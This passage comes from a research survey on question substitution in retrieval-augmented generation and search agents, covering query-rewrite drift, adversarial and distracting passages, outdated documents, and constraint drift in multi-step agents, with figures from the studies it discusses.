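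| How does "taking over payments" work? | 0.83 | What is the process for "taking over payments" in e-commerce platforms? | 0.00 | Yes, it gained a false setting |
| Tax: 1099 paper form | 0.63 | Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions | 0.00 | Yes, it narrowed to one version of the form |
| Does doing your "research"/"homework" on stocks make any sense? | 1.00 | Is conducting independent research on stocks beneficial? | 0.00 | Hardly |

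Kotte classes the first example as a change of terminology, because the relevant document uses "transfer" and never "rollover". The new word may also matter because the rules for Roth IRAs, a type of American retirement account, distinguish transfers from rollovers. The rewrite also assumes that the answer to the user's question is yes. In the last example, the rewriter replaced the informal "homework" with formal language, and the search missed a document that used the informal phrase.

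All four scores fell to zero, although at least one of the rewrites kept the question mostly the same. If a rewriter had dropped "sports" from the question about injuries, it would have changed the question, but the search would still have found the right passage and the ranking score would not have fallen. The 34.7% is therefore how often rewriting made the search worse, and how often it changed the question could be higher or lower.

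Kotte argues that rewriting helps when it moves a query towards the collection's vocabulary and hurts when it moves the query away. In the pandemic queries that improved, the new words were on average 1,153 times as common in the collection as the words they replaced, compared with 2.7 times in the queries that got worse. However, a few extreme replacements account for most of that gap. The medians were 2.5 and 2.0, and the queries that neither improved nor got worse had the highest median, 2.8, so the numbers support the explanation less well than the examples do.

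With the original instructions, rewriting lowered the score for 35.3% of the finance queries. That share fell to 23.6% when the instructions said to keep every technical term, name and number and to add no new constraints, and rose to 42.4% when they invited the model to expand freely. The cautious instructions forbid two of the changes in the table, the false setting and the narrower form, so they probably reduce real changes of meaning as well as chance mismatches in vocabulary.

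Harmful rewrites were hard to predict. Given one harmful and one harmless rewrite, Kotte's predictor identified the harmful one only 59% of the time, even though it used information about the relevant documents that a live system would not have. Always choosing the better of the original query and its rewrite would have raised the average finance score only from 0.500 to 0.530. Leaving the query unchanged therefore does little harm when the question is complete and the field has settled vocabulary.

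### Changes of wording alone

If rewording a question can worsen search results without changing its meaning, it can also worsen the final answer. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* by rewording questions before the assistant saw them. The systems were adaptive, meaning the model decides whether and when to search.

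The team took 500 questions from each of six standard collections and had software make six variants of each, including casual, hard-to-read and misspelt versions. Twelve people also wrote two rewordings each for 600 of the questions. All the variants and rewordings were supposed to keep the original meaning.

Human rewordings reversed one model's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases. Among the software-generated variants, spelling errors did the most damage. On a collection of questions that require several facts, one system's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.6%. When the test used embedding search, the same model's accuracy fell from 59.2% with the original questions to 43.4% with the human rewordings.

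Some rewordings were rougher than "the same meaning" suggests. One misspelt question began "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme", which would puzzle many people. In another case, the human version changed the question from which of two films had the earlier-born director to which director was born first, so the correct answer changed from a film to a person. The scoring looked for the original answer in the reply, so a model that answered the reworded question correctly could be marked wrong.

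The people who prepared the test therefore introduced some question substitution themselves. But the drops also occurred with milder changes, so a wrong answer after rewriting is poor evidence that the rewriter changed the question. A proper test has to compare the original and rewritten questions as well as their answers.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Answers*, describe a rewrite that changes a question's meaning. They built an assistant for government documents that writes its own search queries. A user who had left a company three years earlier asked whether they could "still recover my housing fund contributions". A housing fund is a savings scheme that employers and employees both pay into. The model first searched for "housing fund withdrawal time limit regulations" and then for "housing fund withdrawal conditions for resigned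 employees".

The user wanted to know about recovering contributions from a former employer, but the final query is about withdrawing money from the housing fund. Both involve a former employee, a housing fund and a payment, so passages on withdrawal would look highly relevant. An answer based on them could be correct in every detail and still leave the user not knowing whether the old employer owed them anything.

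The paper gives the example twice, in slightly different words, and does not show the assistant's answer, so it is better as an illustration than as a record of an incident. The scores give it some support. Letting the model write its own queries lowered the score on the two groups of simpler questions, from 89.5 to 86.5 and from 88.5 to 86.0, but raised it by 5 and 10.5 points on the two harder groups. Also searching with the user's original words, a safeguard that other researchers have tried too, more than made up the losses on the simpler questions.

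Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to query drift. That is plausible, since a simple question is usually already a good search query, but they did not count how many rewrites changed the question. The original words helped, but this does not show that drift was the cause, because they would also help a search that had failed because of its vocabulary.

Researchers at Tencent did count changes of meaning, in the search engine for short videos on its messaging app WeChat. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeFair*, studied rewriters that use a person's recent searches and viewing to make short queries more specific. They distinguished two errors:

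- An unsupported addition brings in a detail that appears in neither the query nor the user's history.
- Intent drift brings in or changes a detail that the history does support but that does not fit what the user wants now.

One example is a search for "crepe cake" by someone who has recently been looking for videos of people eating cake, and who watched recipe videos some time before. "Crepe cake eating videos" is a good rewrite. "Dairy-free crepe cake recipe" contains an unsupported addition, because nothing suggests the user avoids dairy. "How to make crepe cake" is intent drift, because the user's interest in recipes, though real, belongs to an earlier search.

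To measure the errors, the team used 12,528 queries that users had gone on to clarify themselves. A language model compared each rewrite with what the user typed next, and its verdicts agreed with human reviewers on 96.6% of a sample of 500. Another 7,168 queries in the test needed no rewriting. These are the results for a large general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for two small models trained for this search engine:

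| Rewriter | Unsupported additions | Intent drift | Rewrote a query that needed no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 4.2% | 46.0% |
| WeWrite-2B | 6.4% | 16.5% | 90.0% |
| WeFair-2B | 2.4% | 5.4% | 46.7% |

Intent drift was two to five times as common as unsupported additions for all three. Checking only whether each added detail has a source would miss most of these errors. The true share of rewrites that changed the user's task is probably even higher, because the team put each faulty rewrite in only one category. The dairy-free recipe, for example, counts only as an unsupported addition, even though it also turns a search for eating videos into a search for recipes.

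Gemini does better than WeFair in the drift column mostly because it rewrote fewer of the queries that needed rewriting, 76.5% compared with 94.5%. Among the queries they rewrote, the drift rates were almost equal, at 5.4% and 5.7%. The drift figures also leave out the queries that needed no change, and both models rewrote nearly half of those.

Ren and colleagues attribute much of the drift to training that rewards a rewriter when people watch the videos it brings up. This reward can favour an entertaining video over the one the user was looking for. They trained WeFair partly on viewing, but in the final stage they rewarded only exact matches with the query the user typed next or with a decision to leave the query unchanged. In a ten-day test with real users, WeFair got 3.0% more clicks than WeWrite, the system already in use, and users retyped their queries 2.4% less often.

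A video search engine returns a list and lets the user choose, so drift there wastes time but does not produce a wrong answer. The definitions still apply to assistants. When ChatGPT uses saved memories, as described earlier, it could likewise add a condition that is true of the user but irrelevant to the question.

In one failure in live use, WeFair dropped a condition from the user's search. A user who had been searching for the video account of a particular city's education bureau typed "education account". WeFair rewrote this as "Education Bureau video account", which was more specific than the query but left out the city. The comparison system's first two results were videos from the right account. With WeFair's rewrite, the first three results were about education elsewhere, and the right account did not appear in the first six.

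## Experiments on whether models notice that a passage answers another question

When a search returns the wrong passages, the model that writes the answer usually still has the user's original question and could notice the mismatch. Vakulenko and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that it will, because the reading model often found the expected answer without the full question. Researchers test whether models notice more directly by giving them a fixed passage and a question that the passage only seems to answer. No search takes place, so a bad query cannot cause any mistakes.

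### Sentences that answer an altered question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built this failure on purpose. They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, each with an answer that appears word for word in its paragraph. They added one sentence to the end of a paragraph, which they made in four steps:

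1. Software altered the question. It replaced nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The software took a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list. Here the fake answer was "Central Park".
3. About 50 rules turned the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
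4. Crowdworkers corrected the language, and other workers threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that contradicted the real answer.

The question is about ABC's domestic distribution, but the added sentence is about NBC's foreign distribution, so a model that replies "Central Park" has answered a similar question instead of the one asked. Unlike the library's page, the added sentence is also false, but a model can avoid the error without detecting that, as long as it detects that the sentence is about something else.

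Models in 2017 mostly failed to notice when a sentence answered a different question. Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models by adding a sentence to each passage that answered a question similar to the one asked. The models' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and is 100 for an exact match, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four models they studied most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

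People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from scoring each question by the worst answer given across up to five added sentences, so a single lapse of attention was enough to lower the score. When one randomly chosen sentence was added instead, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, and the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a loss of almost 29.

The added sentence misled the models more often when the question was long. Of the questions that one model still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Changing one word of a long question leaves most of its words in the added sentence, so the sentence still looks like a match. When a user lists several conditions, a model may therefore be more likely to mistake a passage that meets all but one of them for an answer.

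Training on such sentences raised one model's score on the altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in training, such as "Central Park".

### Questions that the passage cannot answer

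Every question in SQuAD had an answer in its paragraph, so a model could succeed by picking the most likely phrase without checking whether the paragraph answered the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look like the originals but have no answer in the paragraph. Each paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer.

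One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the name of the act looks like an answer. Another paragraph says that the broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers who had at least two premium channels. The matching question asks what BSkyB gave away for free "unconditionally". This closely resembles the library case, since a model that overlooks the word "unconditionally" will find a good answer in the paragraph.

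In a sample of 100 of these questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an opposite, and 9 added or removed a negation. The differences were therefore more varied than in Jia and Liang's test, and the questions were harder than ones that software had made unanswerable by swapping words. The best model scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always abstains. For both models and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible wrong answer the question's writer had in mind.

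Later models closed both gaps, at least by these scores. The top system on SQuAD 2.0 had reached 93.2 by June 2021. On Jia and Liang's test, *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports scores of up to 87.1 with the worst added sentence, well above the 2017 human score, and up to 90.1 with a random one, slightly above the human score for that condition. That model still lost 4.8 points when the random sentence was present, more than people lost.

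*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reduced the loss from the added sentences to 1.1 points by training a model on examples of the same kind, though Jia and Liang's experience with retraining is a good reason to treat that number with caution. The systems that did well on SQuAD 2.0 could likewise train on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions from the same writers. These results show that models can learn to detect a mismatch when they can train on examples like those in the test. They are weaker evidence that an assistant will detect one when it receives an ordinary question and the passage its search engine ranked first.

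### The distracting effect

A passage on a plainly different subject may cause little trouble. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages with instructions to answer only from them, and the model abstained in all 147 runs. A distracting passage, which is on the right subject but does not answer the question, is harder to handle.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to measure how tempting such a passage is. They gave a model a question q and a passage p that did not contain the answer. The prompt told the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage had no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not abstain:

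DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives abstention a probability of 10%, the passage's distracting effect is 0.9. The measure takes little compute because it needs only this probability, which can be obtained without generating an answer. Its weakness is that a model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory counts as distracted. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question, where answering from memory should affect all the scores similarly.

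They collected distracting passages in two ways. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote some of them, in four types:

- A related-topic passage is about something close to the subject of the question. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", it gives the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln.
- A hypothetical passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different. For a question about the traditional gift for a fifth wedding anniversary, it describes a hunting trip that couples supposedly took in ancient Rome.
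- A negation passage mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, for example by calling it a common misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings.
- A modal passage offers a wrong answer as no more than a possibility, such as a way in which the Egyptians "may have" built the pyramids.

The rest came from searches of Wikipedia, with and without a reranker. Some of these searches subtracted the embedding of the correct answer from the embedding of the question, to try to find passages related to the question but not to its answer. The team removed any passage that contained or implied the correct answer. The 4,700 questions came from four standard collections (Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions). The seven models came from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters.

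Among passages without the answer, those that the search ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranker made the top-ranked ones even more distracting. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage reaches the top only if it has features that make it look relevant to the search system, and those features can mislead the answering model too. The comparison doesn't show that reranking makes answers worse overall, because it leaves out the passages that do contain the answer, which a reranker also moves up. It does suggest that when a collection has no answer to the user's question, a better search system will supply a more convincing wrong passage.

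Of the four types of passage that Claude wrote, the related-topic passages, which are the closest to question substitution, were the least distracting, and the modal passages were the most. Models may be fairly good at telling related subjects apart, such as Lincoln and his son, or Claude's related-topic passages may have been too easy. The second explanation fits better with the results for passages from ordinary search, which were among the most distracting of all, although many of them are presumably true statements about something related. For a question about which film featured Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again", Claude wrote about two other Nelson songs and the films that used them, and named the songs. A search engine can find a closer match because it has a whole encyclopaedia to choose from.

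Different models tended to find the same passages distracting, so replacing one model with another may not help much.

The right passage only partly protected the models. Amiraz and colleagues gave each model the passage with the correct answer together with either a weak distractor, with an effect below 0.2, or a hard one, with an effect above 0.8. These are the shares of correct answers on Natural Questions for the model that lost least to hard distractors and the one that lost most:

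| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 81.1% | 80.9% |
| Right passage and a weak distractor | 80.1% | 75.5% |
| Right passage and a hard distractor | 75.2% | 69.4% |

The team trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In half of the examples, one passage was relevant and four were highly distracting, and in the other half all five were distracting. Compared with training on ordinary search results, this raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points. The larger model gained about 2.5 points on three of the four collections and lost slightly on the other.

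Most of the improvement came from questions with no relevant passage in the prompt. On WebQuestions, the smaller model's accuracy on these questions rose from about 21% to 35%. The model must have answered from memory, since the passages did not contain the answers. It had become better at disregarding search results, which is useful for questions about famous people and films but not for questions about a particular library's lending rules, where the model has no answer to recall and should abstain.

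### False statements and true statements about something else

The accuracy figures from this experiment combine two different errors. A model that gives Robert Todd Lincoln's birthday as his father's has used a true statement about someone else, which is question substitution. But when Falcon-3-3B, another of the seven models, was asked to name the film with "On the Road Again", it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* because a distracting passage mentioned the belief that the song was in that film, while explaining that this belief was mistaken. Here the model answered the question asked, but it adopted a false claim about the song.

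Many experiments measure only how readily models adopt false claims. *RAG-Stress* (2026), for example, edits a statement in a passage so that it supports a wrong answer, then counts how often a model switches from a correct answer to the wrong one. The edited passage still answers the question asked, so these results provide little evidence about how models handle passages that answer a different question.

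Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared true passages about something else with false passages about the subject of the question. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an "Insufficient information" option, and gave every question one passage of each kind, both supporting the same wrong answer. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25. The true passage states that the wage was $5.15 on January 1, 1998, and the false passage states that it was $5.15 on the date in the question.

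They tested six open models on the questions that each had answered correctly without any passage. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer that the passage supported, averaged over the six:

| Misleading passage | On its own | Together with the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another date, place or thing | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False, and about what the question asked | 75.4% | 21.0% |

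A true statement about something else was much less misleading than a false one, but models still replaced a correct answer with it more than a quarter of the time. They abstained in only 12% of these cases and otherwise mostly kept their original answer. OLMo-2-13B replaced correct answers 73% of the time, while the other models averaged 21%.

Adding the right passage almost eliminated substitution. The models chose the wrong answer 38% of the time when a false passage came before the right one, and 4% when it came after. The order made hardly any difference when the other passage was true but about something else. This makes sense because the two passages don't conflict, and a model can compare them to find the one that matches the question.

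Differences in the materials probably explain the contrast with Amiraz and colleagues, who found losses of about 6 to 11.5 points. Their hard distractors included denied and speculative claims about the question asked, and the team chose them because they tended to mislead models. Wang and colleagues used short passages that stated their date, place or subject outright. Web pages are often less explicit, so substitution may be more common in practice, as Wang and colleagues point out.

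The choice of questions probably also makes the problem look smaller than it is. An assistant usually searches because the model does not know the answer, but the test included only questions that the models had answered correctly from memory. Some of those answers were lucky guesses. When the team reordered the options in a sample of 200 questions, the models stayed correct on only 62% of the ones they had first got right. Where they stayed correct, true passages about something else misled them 18% of the time, compared with 28% for all the questions they had first got right. The rate must have been considerably higher where the models had guessed, and an assistant working with an unfamiliar library is closer to that situation.

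How often the models were misled also varied with the kind of difference. The wrong passage misled them in 74% of cases when it described a different thing with the same name, such as the Adams Township in another Ohio county. The rate was 8% for one set of questions in which only the place differed. The sets came from different sources and the models knew some subjects better than others, so the kinds of difference can't be reliably ranked from these figures.

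Dropped conditions like "visiting" were the hardest to test. Only 25 of Wang and colleagues' 100 initial questions of this sort passed their checks. One example asks when *Star Wars: The Last Jedi* came out as a digital download, and the passage gives the date of the Blu-ray and DVD release. On the 25 questions, the models switched to the wrong answer in 21% of cases, but never when they also had the right passage. Only 10 to 15 questions counted for each model, so the 21% is weak evidence.

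The team also checked whether the models noticed the mismatch. In a separate request, they asked whether each passage was about the same date, place and thing as the question. The models correctly rejected only 62% of the true passages about something else. Even after a correct rejection, they chose that passage's answer 20% of the time when they had to answer the question. OLMo-2-13B again raised the average, with 62%, but the other five models also did it in 7% to 19% of cases. Noticing a mismatch when asked about it is therefore not enough. (An instruction to use only passages that apply roughly halved the substitutions, mostly because the models abstained much more often.)

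These six models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the team turned off step-by-step reasoning in those that offered it. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and might well do better, though two other tests from the same year give some reason to doubt it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models also fail when a prompt contains distracting material, including documents that a language model wrote to resemble the problem without affecting its answer. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) gave models hints that were true but misleading, and the models' answers matched the hinted option up to 77% of the time. Neither test used passages like those of Wang and colleagues, which answer a question similar to the one asked, so how often the strongest models make this mistake is still unknown.

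### Questions that differ only in their date

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 50 cases in which official guidance had changed on a known date. They gave models the old guidance twice, once with a question set before the change and once with a question set after it. Only the question changed, while the passage, answer options and instructions stayed the same.

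Four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, changed their answers only a little when the date changed. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47, or in all 50 if the information was in a small table. The two smaller models improved less.

The poor results with dates alone are partly understandable, because guidance from several years ago may still be in force and nothing in the passage indicated that it wasn't. But an assistant faces the same problem whenever it finds an old page, and it could at least tell the user how old the page is. The experiment also suggests that a library page is much safer if it states that the rule excludes visiting students than if it doesn't mention them.

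Ahmed and colleagues also counted how often outdated guidance overturned an answer that a model had got right without it. When the prompt gave the document's year, this happened to 37% of a Qwen model's answers and 30% of a Llama model's. These cases are reasonable examples of question substitution, because the model treated an earlier year's correct answer as today's. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised the figures to 75% and 66%.

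A newer commercial model, GPT-5.5, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, probably because the study's main prompt described the outdated document as "most current" and instructed the model to follow it. The label was false, so a model that relied on it was misled about what is current, which is different from overlooking a date in the question.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) reports a larger test that includes questions about French tax rules at a stated time. One asks for the standard rate of corporate income tax for financial years that began on or after 1 January 2018. The expected answer is 33.333%, whereas the rate for profits made in 2024 is 25%. In one version of the test, the models could retrieve only current law. To be accurate, they would then often have to reply that the retrieved text does not cover the year in question.

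Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, examined eleven models' answers to 209 of these questions. When the models could search only current law, they gave 2,027 wrong answers, 79.5% of which matched an amount in another version of the same tax code article. Excluding answers that also matched a different amount in the correct version lowers the share to 65.6%. When the models answered from memory, the equivalent shares were 32.6% and 21.4%. Coincidence explains little of this, because when Feng shuffled the answers among the questions, only 7% to 12% of each model's wrong answers matched any version of the article.

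The comparison with answers from memory is strong evidence that the current text led models to answer for the wrong date. About 60% of the wrong answers were amounts that appear in today's version but not in the one that applied. Some of these may not be question substitution, because Feng classified each wrong reply by the first amount in it. A reply that gave today's rate and then warned that it might not apply to 2018 would count the same as one that presented today's rate as the answer, although only the second misleads the user.

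It can also be impossible to tell from a wrong answer which question the model answered. In a separate test without passages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's July 2025 income limit for parents on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. That was wrong, but it matched Iowa's current limit and Oklahoma's limit in 2018. The model could have mixed up the states or the years, or it could have guessed.

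## Experiments on agents that search in several steps

The experiments in the previous section gave a model a fixed set of passages. A search agent is a language model that runs several searches in turn, so it can also carry a mistake from one search into the next.

Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to a shared research search engine. On average, 54% of the new words an agent added to a query had already appeared in results from the same session. This is what we would expect if names from one page often end up in the next search, though it doesn't prove that the agent took the words from those results.

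### Three kinds of drift

*BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which a search can move away from the question while each step looks reasonable. In its example, the question identifies a physicist (Albert Einstein) by the year of an award and the reason for it, and the agent has to connect his university studies with a city.

- In wrong-anchor drift, a related person or thing in the results becomes the new target. The agent comes across Philipp Lenard, who also studied the photoelectric effect, and pursues him instead of Einstein.
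- In constraint drift, the agent drops a condition, such as the year of the award or the reason for it.
- In local-topic drift, a side topic takes over. The agent explores the history of the photoelectric effect and doesn't get back to where the physicist studied.

One kind of error can lead to another. Lenard also won a Nobel Prize in physics, so an agent that has dropped the year and the reason has fewer details with which to rule him out. Once it searches for Lenard's university, the results will be about him and may answer that question clearly and accurately. An agent that strays into the history of physics may instead run out of searches.

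*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web searches about Korean subjects, reports similar failures. Many errors arose after a model had already found some of the right evidence, and the model could then replace the intended target with a prominent entity.

### Training an agent to return to the question

Niu and colleagues built a training method, also called BOUND, to correct drift at the step where it happens. It has five stages:

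1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, searches for answers to 983 questions that each require several facts.
2. At each step, a larger model, the teacher, writes a brief with five fields: the original target, the key conditions, the evidence confirmed so far, the information still missing, and whether the search has drifted.
3. The teacher uses the brief to judge the small model's next step. It does not see what that step found, or the correct answer. If it detects a specific error that it can fix, it writes a better step.
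4. If the search ended in a wrong answer, the better step and the original one form a pair. If the search succeeded, the method instead pairs the first well-supported answer with an unnecessary further search.
5. The small model trains on 2,424 of these pairs, learning to prefer the better step in each.

Both steps in a pair start from the same question, search history and evidence. In the Einstein example, the worse step might be a search for Lenard's university and the better one a search for Einstein's.

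The last stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to increase

β [log(π(y⁺ | s) / π₀(y⁺ | s)) − log(π(y⁻ | s) / π₀(y⁻ | s))]

Here, s is the situation, y⁺ is the better step and y⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a step, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a scaling constant. The expression grows when the model favours the better step more than it did before training. The trained model then searches without the teacher or the brief.

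Niu and colleagues compared this with ordinary trajectory training, in which the small model learns to imitate the teacher's complete searches. They used Bamboogle, a set of questions that need two or more facts, and BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set with a fixed collection of documents:

| Training | Bamboogle, exact answers | BrowseComp-Plus, correct answers | BrowseComp-Plus, relevant documents found |
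|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Imitating complete searches | 36.8% | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| BOUND | 42.4% | 29.6% | 32.1% |

BOUND beat trajectory training by 5.6 points on Bamboogle and 4.8 on BrowseComp-Plus. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gain there amounts to seven questions. The gain on BrowseComp-Plus is statistically significant.

These scores measure how often the model answers correctly, not how often it drifts. Some of the pairs teach the model when to stop searching, so it could improve without drifting any less. Two further comparisons give indirect evidence about drift. When the teacher worked without the brief, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was only 21.2%, worse than with trajectory training. Accuracy was also 21.2% when the teacher had the brief but could not offer corrections that changed the direction of the search. But the brief covers evidence and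 gaps as well as the target and conditions, so removing all of it doesn't show which part helped.

The team also checked 50 search steps by hand and found drift in 13. The teacher judged 47 of the 50 correctly with the brief and 45 without it. With the brief, it raised one false alarm instead of four, but missed two cases of drift instead of one. This check measured only the teacher's accuracy, and the team did not count how often the trained agent drifted.

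The direct evidence about the trained agent is three selected examples. In one, the answer had to be a video game released between 2001 and 2007 that met certain conditions on its developer and publisher. The agent with trajectory training ignored the date range and answered *It Takes Two*, released in 2021. The BOUND agent followed it and correctly answered *Law & Order: Justice Is Served*. The examples make it believable that the method reduces drift, but they can't show by how much.

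### Where failed searches go wrong

The Lenard example suggests that the decisive mistake comes early. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this by classifying failed searches by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, the web-browsing test from which BrowseComp-Plus derives, about 78% of failures arose while the agent was still exploring possible directions, compared with only about 6% on GAIA, which has more varied tasks.

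Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, looked instead at when errors occurred during a search. They marked the earliest step that established each failure in 1,243 failed searches by eight models. In 45.9% of cases, that step came in the final third, so checking only the first few queries would miss many of the errors. The two studies' results are compatible, because an agent can still be exploring late in a search, and the models and questions also differed.

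Liang and colleagues sorted the failures into six causes, including neglecting a condition and confusing how entities are related. The most common, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers. Only one person labelled each search, with suggestions from a language model, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The clearest evidence of lost conditions comes from *SGR-Bench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 tasks for specialised data websites where the right figures appear only after the user sets filters such as reporting period, population or region. In 156 failed searches, the most common errors were drifting to the wrong part of the website's data (37.2%) and applying the wrong criterion (27.6%). Errors in assembling the final answer accounted for only 10.3%.

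GPT-5.5, the best system, scored 66% when the team marked values individually but 43% when every value in a row had to be right. The team deliberately kept tasks that an earlier model could only partly solve, so these percentages don't reflect performance on ordinary questions. An official figure for the wrong year or population is grounded in a source but answers a different question.

### Questions with missing conditions

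An agent can't preserve a condition that the user never typed. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied such omissions in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, using conversations they collected between three junior researchers and a search agent. In 176 cases, a researcher's final question contained information missing from the first attempt. Of these first attempts, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a place or period, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

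The team then altered complete questions from three research benchmarks. They made separate versions that removed scope, replaced technical terms with vague ones, or removed preferences, and another version that combined all the changes that applied. Three agents answered the questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. A language model graded every answer against the requirements of the original question.

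On the largest benchmark, the vaguest versions of the questions lowered the agents' average scores by 60% to 65%. For the two agents that cited sources, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. One question asked about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards coughing up blood and bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

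Strictly speaking, this is open ambiguity and not question substitution, because the agent never received the missing condition. Some loss was unavoidable, but the agents could at least have pointed out that the question was vague. The table shows how they responded to the vaguest versions, with the range across the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
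|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

"Did not notice" means neither the answer nor the recorded reasoning acknowledged the gap. A language model assigned these labels, which closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses.

For three of the four kinds of altered question, scores fell more when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed no problem. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful, because agents may notice only the more serious gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The scoring is probably also unfair to clarifying questions, because a reply that only asks what the user meant can hardly meet the needs of the complete question.

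### Why a useful change can look like drift

Wen and colleagues also measured how far each search moved, using a formula from Ning and colleagues:

drift = 1 − cos(e(q₁), e(qₘ))

Here q₁ is the agent's first search query and qₘ is its last. Compared with the complete questions, only the vaguest versions significantly increased drift for all three agents. Removing just the scope or just the technical terms increased it significantly only for DR Tulu, and removing preferences did not increase it significantly for any agent.

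Wen and colleagues caution that the formula measures the distance between two queries, not the distance from what the user wanted to know. In the library example, an agent might first search for "visiting students borrow August" and end with "students borrow August". With the simple word-counting embedding used earlier, the cosine is 0.87, so drift is only 0.13, even though the agent has dropped "visiting", the condition that matters.

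Now suppose the agent learns that the library calls visiting students "guest readers", and ends with the query "guest reader lending rules". The two queries share no words, so drift is 1, although this is a much better search. A trained embedding would bring the second pair closer together, but you still couldn't tell from its score which change was right.

A question with several parts also requires large changes between search queries. After identifying Einstein, an agent should stop searching for the award and start searching for his university. Ning and colleagues found average drift of 0.28 in sessions that required reasoning and 0.21 in fact-finding sessions. Their logs don't record whether the agents answered correctly, so the higher drift could come from mistakes or progress.

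Zhou and colleagues did compare changes of direction with success. They divided each search into stretches in which consecutive queries pursued the same candidate or idea, and calculated

switch rate = (T − 1) / N

where T is the number of stretches and N is the number of queries. Ten queries in four stretches give a rate of 0.3. On BrowseComp, agents succeeded most often when they investigated specific candidates and also switched often. Those that investigated specific candidates but rarely switched succeeded only 25% of the time, and those that switched often without specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time. These are correlations, but they are a good reason not to treat every change of direction as an error.

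The team's method, HypoSearch, explores several directions before choosing one. If the next step is unclear, a model proposes up to five starting points, and a separate search follows each. Another model then compares the evidence with the conditions in the original question and either answers or starts another round.

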